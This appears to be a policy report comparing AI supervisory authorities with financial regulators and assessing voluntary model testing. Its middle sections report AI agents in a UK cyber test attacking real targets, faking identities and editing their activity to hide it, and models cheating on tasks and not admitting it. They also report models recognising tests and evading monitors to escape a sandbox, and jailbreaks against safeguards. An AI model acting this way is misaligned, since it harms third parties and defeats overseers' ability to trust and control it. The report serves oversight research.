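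## Which AI authorities already have powers like a supervisor's?

The Commerce Department stopped Fable with an export rule not written for AI models. The European Union has a dedicated law, the AI Act, adopted in June 2024. It gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, most of a bank supervisor's powers over companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe. Several American states, South Korea and China have also passed binding rules for developers, but their authorities have fewer powers or different aims.

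### What the European AI Office can demand

The AI Office is a department of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models. Most of the powers formally belong to the Commission, and the Office uses them on its behalf. Under the EU AI Act, a company that puts a model on the EU market is a provider, wherever its headquarters are.

The EU's AI Act requires all providers to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models, which the act describes as posing "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce the danger of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control among those dangers. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training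 took more than 10^25 computing operations.

Under Article 91 of the act, the European Commission can demand a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to judge whether the provider is obeying the law. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the demand and set a deadline. A provider's lawyers may answer for it, but the provider remains responsible if the answer is false or incomplete.

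Article 92 lets the Office evaluate a model if the documents aren't enough to tell whether the provider is complying, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk. A formal alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can prompt such an investigation. Before evaluating a model, the Office must consult a board of representatives from the member states.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) spells out how much access the evaluators can get. The Commission can demand:

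- the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model
- access to the computers that host it
- the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it is running
- any level of access that the provider's own employees have

It can also make the provider switch off logs of what the evaluators do, which keeps the provider from training its next model on the test questions.

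Employee-level access would also let an evaluator check whether an engineer can turn off a model's safeguards. But this is access to a model and its systems. Article 92 does not mention questioning staff or entering offices, which bank examiners do routinely.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. It must consider any ownership or staff they share with AI companies, and any contracts they had with a provider in the previous 12 months. That could rule out some of the best candidates, because specialist testing firms often work for developers.

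### Orders and fines

Article 93 lets the Commission tell a provider to meet its documentation duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The article's term for these instructions, "requests", is misleading because the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one.

Before an order to reduce a systemic risk, the Office must also have evaluated the model and found grounds for serious concern. An American bank supervisor can order a change because it judges a practice unsafe, but the Office needs a technical finding, which takes skilled testers and time to produce. If the provider offers during talks to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer binding, similar to the consent order that Wells Fargo accepted.

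Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if the provider breaks the act's rules, gives misleading information, withholds access to a model or fails to carry out a corrective measure. The Commission must first show the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Unlike bank supervisors, the Commission has no power under the act to ban an executive from the industry.

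The implementing regulation also gives the Commission an emergency power to keep a model off the European market before it opens formal proceedings, if it sees an apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious damage. This is the closest European equivalent to the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, but it has a published legal test.

A provider must notify the Commission when it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models, but it does not need a licence or prior approval to release the model.

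### What the Office has done since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties they enforce. By then the EU had amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus package, which postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explained, while the package was still being negotiated, that the delay would not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 shows no change to them. More detailed procedures followed on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

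The Office prefers to start with technical talks and reserves its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough, according to the European Commission's published answer to providers, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Bank supervisors work in much the same way, and providers now have the same reason as banks to take these talks seriously, because the Office can use its formal powers if talking fails.

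The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They were titled "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor a model's use after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a further request and then fine it.

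The Office faced a harder case after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations over the summer. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told such providers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall a model in an extreme case, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites the Euronews report, the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office thought these insufficient and sent formal requests.

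In November the Commission asked both companies further questions, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

So far the Commission has used its power to demand information, but it has announced no compulsory evaluations, corrective measures or fines. Uuk also describes an open letter in which three research and advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to go further, first with evaluations and then, if necessary, with fines and removal from the market.

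### Can the Office use its powers well?

The most immediate doubt is legal, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that this exemption puts tests like the one OpenAI's agents escaped from outside the Office's reach. The Commission can reasonably reply that the act also requires providers of the most advanced models to address systemic risks that stem from a model's development, and that this duty would mean little if it began only on release. But no court has ruled on the point, and if the lawyers are right, the EU has much the same gap as Britain, where regulators wait until somebody uses a model.

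A supervisor also needs enough staff to use its powers, as the Dallas thrifts showed. According to Lawfare, Pour Demain, a think tank that also signed the open letter, found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate. It recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that providers still largely decide for themselves what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing. They don't have to disclose these as decisions. An evaluator with full access could therefore confirm that a developer ran its tests without learning why it stopped when it did. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of such choices, which would leave companies free to make them. This improvement would take little effort, but it would not tell the Office which choices were bad.

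The open letter also complains that the act's strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations. Its signatories want the EU to be able to check companies' claims, such as those about computing power. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the developers' offices, which would be closer to how examiners work in the largest banks.

The Office also lacks the political independence that the Basel principles recommend. It is part of the European Commission, which negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the companies the Office supervises are based. The commissioners who must approve a fine on OpenAI will know that it would have diplomatic as well as legal consequences.

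### New York puts a financial supervisor in charge

In New York, a financial supervisor will oversee frontier AI developers once the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. The New York State Senate's text of the act places the office that will administer it inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises state-chartered banks and insurers. The office reports to the superintendent of financial services.

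New York's office is called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust). The state appointed Marc Gilman in September to oversee compliance with the act, according to Beinsure's *New York opens AI office* (2026). DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November.

New York's AI safety act covers models whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), these companies must register and publish a safety framework, and frontier developers of any size must report serious incidents and publish information about their models.

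Registration looks a little like licensing. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner. But the statement mainly identifies the business, and a company can file it without showing that its model is safe. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, according to AI Law Wiki, which is small for a company with $500 million in revenue.

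The fees are a more useful borrowing from finance, because they make DIGIT's budget, like a British financial regulator's, less dependent on legislators.

#### Incident reports

A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state. According to IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, the report must include the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The internal-use requirement matters because outsiders have few other ways to learn what happens before a release.

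The definition of an incident is narrow, however. Loss of control of a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage.

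Under these definitions, a developer might not have to report a repeat of the Hugging Face hack. Nobody was hurt in that hack, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion, so the developer would have to report a repeat only if the agents had used that kind of deception. A bank must tell its supervisor about serious problems well before they become disasters, and DIGIT may need to use its rulemaking power to get similar warning.

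The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, which may make companies more candid but prevents outsiders from judging how DIGIT responds. Other states could still see them. Keshav Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests sending them through a platform that state financial regulators already use to exchange confidential information.

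#### Who enforces the act

According to the law firm Davis Polk, DIGIT administers the act and enforces some of its provisions against large developers, while the state's attorney general enforces others. Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Private citizens cannot sue under the act.

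Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Legislators originally set them at $10 million and $30 million, then cut them in amendments that Hochul required before signing. For the smallest company in the top group, $3 million is about 0.6% of annual revenue, compared with the EU's 3%.

The Department of Financial Services can send examiners into a bank it has chartered. The RAISE Act relies on filings instead, and gives DIGIT no comparable right to inspect a developer and no power to order a fix or stop a release. In September, Hochul was considering further safeguards, including a "kill switch", according to Beinsure.

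The standard that DIGIT enforces also has a gap. A large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework, so a company that promises little can easily comply. A bank can't choose its own minimum capital. State senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a bill in May 2026 that would require DIGIT to set minimum standards for the frameworks, but it was still in committee that month, according to LegiList's *S 10456* (2026).

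### California and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, a year before New York's act, and New York's amendments borrowed heavily from it. The two laws require the same frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. They differ in who receives the information and how quickly.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers. The office is a sensible place to send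 a warning about an imminent attack, but it has no tradition of supervising companies, and SB 53 does not require it to supervise developers.

Illinois has gone further than New York and California on verification. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) notes that Illinois's SB 315 starts in 2027. From 2028, large frontier developers must undergo an independent audit every year. An auditor can check whether a company's engineers follow its published framework. New York and California leave that check largely to the company and its whistleblowers.

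The rigor of these audits will depend heavily on who picks the auditor and whether a regulator can reject the choice, as British financial regulators can with a "skilled person". The auditors will also need a standard to audit against. If the only standard is the developer's own framework, they can check whether the company kept its promises but not whether those promises were good enough.

### The clause in Britain's cyber bill

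Britain may acquire some inspection powers over AI through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill updates rules from 2018 under which regulators oversee the computer security of essential services, such as electricity, water and hospitals. On 26 October 2026 the government added a clause on AI, which provides for inspectors, tests and penalties.

The clause's powers apply to regulated operators, so a company would not come under them merely because it had built a frontier model. It would have to be a regulated operator itself, or ministers would have to bring it within the rules. Press accounts disagree about whom the clause covers, probably because it leaves key terms to later regulations. Smith's report, for example, presents it as a power over foreign AI firms. Ministers could use the regulations to cover a developer whose model runs inside a power company, or only the power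 company.

Even on the broader reading of the clause, a regulator testing AI in a hospital or an electricity network would usually see it only after release, so the clause would not replace pre-deployment testing. Parliament had not passed the bill when Smith reported on the clause, and the regulations can come only after the bill passes.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act resembles the European law in outline. The science minister can order corrections, demand documents and send officials into a company's premises to inspect its records. The duties to assess and manage safety risks apply to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, and large foreign companies must appoint a representative in Korea. But the fines are much smaller than Europe's, and the government promised companies a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. Bad publicity and the loss of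 the government's goodwill would do a frontier developer far more harm than the fines.

China comes closest to licensing. Since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, chiefly the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. More than 300 services had registered by the end of 2024. The companies test their models against a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and officials can demand explanations of the training data and algorithms, order corrections and suspend a service. But much of the testing concerns political content rather than catastrophic risk. For example, it checks whether a model refuses questions that the government considers subversive. The rules also exempt models that a company has not offered to the public in mainland China, so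 a developer can build and use a dangerous model internally without registering it.

### The five powers side by side

The bank supervisor in the table is an American or British one, and the securities regulator is the SEC. The entries show what the law allows, and the two newest authorities have done much less than it allows.

| Authority | Licensing | Compelled information | Examination | Corrective direction | Sanction |
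|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank supervisor | Yes | Yes | Yes, including premises and staff | Yes, before harm occurs | Fines, bans on individuals, loss of licence |
| Securities regulator | Registration, with no approval of the business plan | Yes, with a court's help if someone refuses | Yes, for a sample of registered firms | Mostly through settlements and court cases | Yes, but contested fraud penalties need a jury trial |
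| UK AISI | No | No | By invitation | No, only suggestions | No |
| CAISI | No | No | By invitation | No, only suggestions | No |
| EU AI Office, through the Commission | No, but it can keep a model off the market in an emergency | Yes | Yes, for models and the systems that run them | Yes, including withdrawal and recall | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| New York's DIGIT | Registration, with no safety approval | Yes, through disclosure statements and incident reports | No | No | Fines, with enforcement shared with the attorney general |

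## What can voluntary testing establish about a developer?

UK AISI and CAISI have none of the five supervisory powers, but they have found serious faults in widely used AI products, and developers have fixed many of those faults. A government can learn a good deal about a particular model from voluntary testing, but less about the company behind it, because the company decides what the testers see.

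### What the institutes have found and had fixed

The UK government reported that UK AISI's testers found a way past the safeguards of every system they tried. But the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase.

According to a UK government factsheet, the institute passes its findings to developers, who use them to strengthen their safeguards. The institute probably deserves some credit for the improvement, but it's hard to say how much, since developers also employ their own testers and have commercial reasons to prevent misuse.

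The American institute, CAISI, has fewer published successes. OpenAI says that in 2025 CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with hidden instructions to the agent could take over the user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

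CAISI didn't need permission to test DeepSeek's published models. With a common jailbreak, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the same tests. CAISI has instructions to defend American technology abroad, so it would be useful for another institute to repeat the comparison.

When testers find a fault, the evidence is solid because the developer can rerun the attack and see it work. Finding no fault is much weaker evidence that none exists. For instance, testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5 before its launch, but this did not rule out a universal jailbreak.

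Testers also have to check that a model got its score without cheating. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that UK AISI checked five models for cheating on cyber tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked.

### The July 2026 cyber tests

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a testing system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They found that an AI agent in a cyber test had been targeting real people.

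UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes tests that used cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to solve a security problem, such as finding a protected piece of data. To compare an old range with a new one, staff ran seven models on them, for a total of 122 runs. They gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. They also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. The institute can do this because developers treat it as a trusted testing partner.

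In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the task. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Staff found no such actions in the 44 runs with the other five models.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same problem, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, and the institute has found no evidence of real-world harm.

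These numbers are a poor guide to how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere. Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained effort. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the problem without going beyond the task. The mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents behaved this way even with the instructions they needed. The institute also can't yet say when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

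Anthropic and OpenAI had let the institute remove their filters, and it published findings that embarrassed both of them. The episode also embarrassed the institute, which had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved and had nobody monitoring the runs live. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its network controls and introduced live monitoring. By 1 October it could resume most testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). An institute with a legal right to demand models would need these precautions even more, because developers could no longer withhold a model from a careless tester.

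### Why developers let testers in

The institutes give developers skilled testing, some of which isn't available elsewhere because it draws on secret knowledge. A developer unsure whether its model's answer about a pathogen is dangerous may have nobody else to ask.

Reputation also matters. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything relevant to them, because some of the information would help criminals or competitors. Outside evaluators can review this information and publish their conclusions. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4.

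Developers also have reason to fear what governments might do if they refuse. After the Commerce Department stopped Fable, OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The same companies have since signed public promises. Anthropic, for example, joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

A developer that expects a bad result has less reason to volunteer for testing. A careful company gets a useful report and some good publicity, while a careless one may get a list of faults that it would have to fix before a launch.

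### What the developer decides

Developers share unreleased models more readily than they did in early 2024. In a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey on outside testing, OpenAI said it gave assessors of its o3 model early checkpoints (copies saved during training) and the versions it was considering for launch. It named the American and British institutes among its partners. By late 2026, UK AISI was testing unreleased models with their safeguards switched off.

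Access has therefore become earlier and deeper, but the developer still controls it in four ways.

In voluntary testing, the developer chooses which version of a model the testers see. If it keeps training the model afterward, the released version may behave differently from the one they tested.

The developer also chooses when testing happens. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders often received a model only shortly before its public release. The Hugging Face hack happened much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model could not have prevented it. Apollo is a private evaluator that wants to work inside developers' offices, so it has an interest in arguing for earlier testing. The argument is still sound, because a model can do damage inside its developer's own systems before launch.

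The developer also decides how much access a tester gets. A tester who can only send questions to a model can't learn whether the company's monitors cover every internal use, or what its engineers do after an alarm. Apollo notes that many risks depend on such procedures as much as on the model.

Finally, the developer can limit what testers publish. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access to their most capable internal models. Each company then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. Government testers also withhold information. In December 2026, UK AISI published results for a model it identified only as DERWENT and did not name the developer. A bank or hospital reading the results could not tell whether it was already that developer's customer.

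### When a model suspects a test

Even full access to a model can't show how it behaves when nobody is testing it. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends.

Researchers call this evaluation awareness. A model that recognises tests could behave well in them and badly elsewhere. The institute found that models sometimes change their behaviour when observed, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. However, the 96% figure does not show that this model's suspicion made it behave better.

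The same study, which Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, set out in full, found that models are also becoming harder to watch in use. Supervising software often reads the reasoning that a model writes down as it works, so a model that can do difficult work without writing it down leaves less to check. 凤凰网 gives two of the measurements:

- OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes.
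- Researchers told models to break out of a simulated, weakly protected sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. When Mythos 5.2 made the attempt, it escaped without an alarm 45% of the time, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of its runs, and its safeguards were switched off.

Even if a statute compelled developers to hand over their models for testing, a model might still behave differently under test than in ordinary use. Car regulators faced a similar problem with Volkswagen, whose diesel cars ran cleaner when their software detected an official emissions test. The tests were compulsory, and the cars passed them for years until researchers measured emissions on the road. The nearest equivalent for AI is to examine records of a model's ordinary use. The developer holds most of those records, so an institute that can't trust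 its own tests has a greater need for a right to inspect them.

### An invented example

Suppose developers want to release 100 models, 20 of which are unsafe. A test catches 80% of the unsafe models tested, and no safe model fails. If a model fails, an authority may or may not be able to block its release.

| Situation | Unsafe models released | All models released | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|
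| Developers must submit every model, and the authority blocks failures | 4 | 84 | 4.8% |
| Half of the unsafe models avoid the test, and the authority blocks failures | 12 | 92 | 13% |
| Nobody can block a release | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| Developers must submit every model and the authority blocks failures, but the test catches only 40% | 12 | 92 | 13% |

Under voluntary testing, ten unsafe models are never tested. The test catches eight of the other ten, which leaves 12 unsafe models among the 92 released. The bottom row shows the same result for compulsory testing when models recognise the test and half of those it would have caught behave well during it.

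The numbers are made up, and real models do not divide neatly into safe and unsafe. They do help to show what each power would add:

- **Compelled information** lets the authority learn that all 100 models exist and read the developers' own test results.
- **Examination** brings in the ten unsafe models whose developers would have stayed away.
- **Corrective direction** stops the 16 models that fail. Without it, the authority knows about 16 unsafe models but can't keep them off the market.
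- **Sanctions** give developers a reason to obey.
- **Licensing** keeps a model off the market until the authority approves it. Otherwise, a developer can launch while the authority is still deciding.

The 20% row overstates the number of unsafe models released under the present system, because developers voluntarily fix many of the faults that testers report. If developers repaired half of the 16 failing models, 12 of the 100 released models would be unsafe.

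Publishing refusals would also help, even if nobody had the power to block a release. Suppose the developers of ten unsafe models and ten safe ones decline the test, while the authority can still block any tested model that fails. Of the 72 models that pass, two are unsafe, or 2.8%. Of the 20 untested models, half are unsafe. A customer who knows which models went untested can avoid them or ask for a discount, and some developers would submit their models to escape suspicion. If refusals stay secret, the customer can't tell the tested models from the untested ones, and 13% of the 92 are unsafe.

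Governments do not routinely publish refusals. The public learned of Anthropic's two refusals in September 2026 from the press. A list without reasons would have made these refusals look worse than they were, because the White House had asked developers to hold models back. A useful register would have to include the developer's reason for each refusal.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

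Private evaluators have begun to fill part of the gap. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access" and compared them with the supervisors who work inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the commitment and rejects the comparison.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR had started work. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, a workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can require certain redactions but cannot veto METR's conclusions.

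Sam Altman had promised employee-level access at OpenAI too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes pilots, announced in November, in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than Altman promised. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

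The terms differ among the four. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its conditions in unusual detail, so Transluce's pilot is the best case to compare with METR and a real examiner.

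| | American bank examiner | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | A legal right, with penalties for refusal | By invitation | By invitation for six weeks; OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any extra access |
| Redaction | The bank can't remove anything before the agency reads the findings | Anthropic can redact non-public information; METR can disclose that it did | OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce can disclose whether they affected its conclusions |
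| Publication | Reports are normally confidential, but formal orders are usually public | METR publishes its findings | Transluce publishes findings on released models only |
| Dismissal | The bank can't dismiss the examiner | Anthropic can end the arrangement | The pilot ends after six weeks, and the companies have not settled the terms of a follow-up |
| Power to order change | The agency can issue binding orders | None | None |

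The public can read at least part of the evaluators' work, while a bank examiner's report stays secret. But the agency that receives the examiner's report has the whole document and the power to act on it. Transluce, by contrast, will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can press OpenAI's managers, but it belongs to the organisation that Transluce is assessing.

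Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. These are ordinary conditions for capture, the risk that Woods described among bank supervisors. But METR accepts no payment from Anthropic for its assessments and has criticised the company in public. In May, METR (2026) concluded that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because that part relied on a small staff survey.

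Embedded testers have also found faults that a test of a finished model would miss. METR's *Updates* lists two exercises in 2026, each lasting three weeks, in which its staff attacked the internal systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents. The staff found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

### What METR could tell the public

METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 is the best test so far of what employee-like access can achieve. METR asked how much AI is speeding up the development of better AI. The answer affects how much time governments and companies have to prepare, and outsiders can't work it out from a released model.

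According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks estimating how fast Anthropic was improving its models, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain and would not have been surprised by a multiple nearer 1.3 or 3. They guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%.

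Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private reports, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. In the private report, the company gave a central estimate only slightly under two and conceded that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

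In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in July had been low, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. That finding depended on the company's internal records and on a threshold the company applied to itself, so no test of a released model could have produced it.

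Readers can check little of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the information could accelerate other developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The redactions left its highest-level conclusions about risk intact.

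Anthropic's reason for not publishing its methods is plausible, because if they really do double the pace of progress, publishing them could make the danger worse. Publishing a bank's secrets could also do harm, so the bank shows them to a supervisor instead. An examiner who suspected that a bank had passed one of its own warning limits would take the full evidence to an agency that could order the bank to respond. METR had to give its conclusion to a public that could not see most of the best evidence, and it had no authority to make Anthropic act on the conclusion.

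## Can a network of institutes without legal powers verify anything?

METR worked inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. A government that doubts a developer in another country may have neither an invitation nor legal power over the company. It then has to rely on what the authorities in that country can find out and are willing to share.

Financial supervisors have had this problem for decades. Large banks operate in dozens of countries, and a fraudster can trade shares in one country through an account in another. Supervisors deal with it mainly through transgovernmental networks, which, like the AI safety institutes' network, can't command a country.

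### How bank supervisors agree on standards

The Basel Committee's *Charter* gives the committee no formal authority over states and its decisions no legal force. The committee usually meets three times a year and decides by consensus. Each member institution should send an official senior enough to commit the institution at home. Members promise to put the committee's standards into domestic rules by an agreed date and to take part in peer reviews of those rules.

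The committee can work without legal powers because its members have them. If it agrees that banks should hold more capital against a certain kind of loan, the agreement itself doesn't bind any bank. Each country then imposes the requirement under its own law, and its supervisor examines the banks and acts against any that fall short.

### The securities regulators' memorandum

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the worldwide association of securities regulators, goes further and screens its members for the legal powers they need to help one another investigate. The screening is part of the agreement under which they give that help, the *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding* (2002).

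For example, suppose someone uses a foreign bank account to buy shares in an American company the day before a takeover. The SEC can see the trade but not who made it. It writes to the regulator in the bank's country, sets out the facts and names the records it wants. That regulator requires the bank to produce them and can also seek statements from the people involved.

The memorandum is not legally binding, and a regulator can leave with 30 days' notice. But signatories accept terms that rule out most of the usual excuses:

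- They confirm that no secrecy law should stop them from collecting the records or passing them on.
- They help even if the conduct under investigation would be legal in their own country.
- They keep what they receive confidential and use it only for the agreed purposes, mainly enforcement.
- If they refuse a request, they give reasons. The permitted grounds include a conflict with domestic law and "public interest or essential national interest".

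An applicant answers a nine-part questionnaire and attaches copies of its laws. It must identify the provisions that let it, or another public body in its country, obtain trading and bank records, find out who really owns a company, and take or compel statements. It must also show that it may send this information abroad even when it has no interest in the case. Officials from other regulators check the answers against the laws, a screening group makes a recommendation, and the chairs of three IOSCO bodies decide. A rejected applicant can ask IOSCO's board to review the decision.

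A member whose law does not provide the required powers can commit to seeking them, and IOSCO then lists it in Appendix B. In 2010 the membership asked every member on that list to qualify by January 2013. When the deadline passed, 97 members had signed and 28 had not. IOSCO (2013) set out a timetable of penalties for those that had not signed. From September 2013 they could not nominate candidates for leadership posts. They would lose their places on policy committees in June 2014 and their votes in September 2014.

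Most of the gap has since closed. The memorandum had eight signatories in its first year, according to IOSCO (2022), and signing is now a condition of full membership. IOSCO's *Annual Report 2024* counts 130 signatories at the end of that year, with six members still on Appendix B. The *2026 Work Program* (IOSCO, 2026) counts 131. Signatories exchanged information 56 times in 2003 and 6,359 times in 2024. IOSCO can't pass laws, but the list and the penalties probably helped regulators persuade their legislatures to act.

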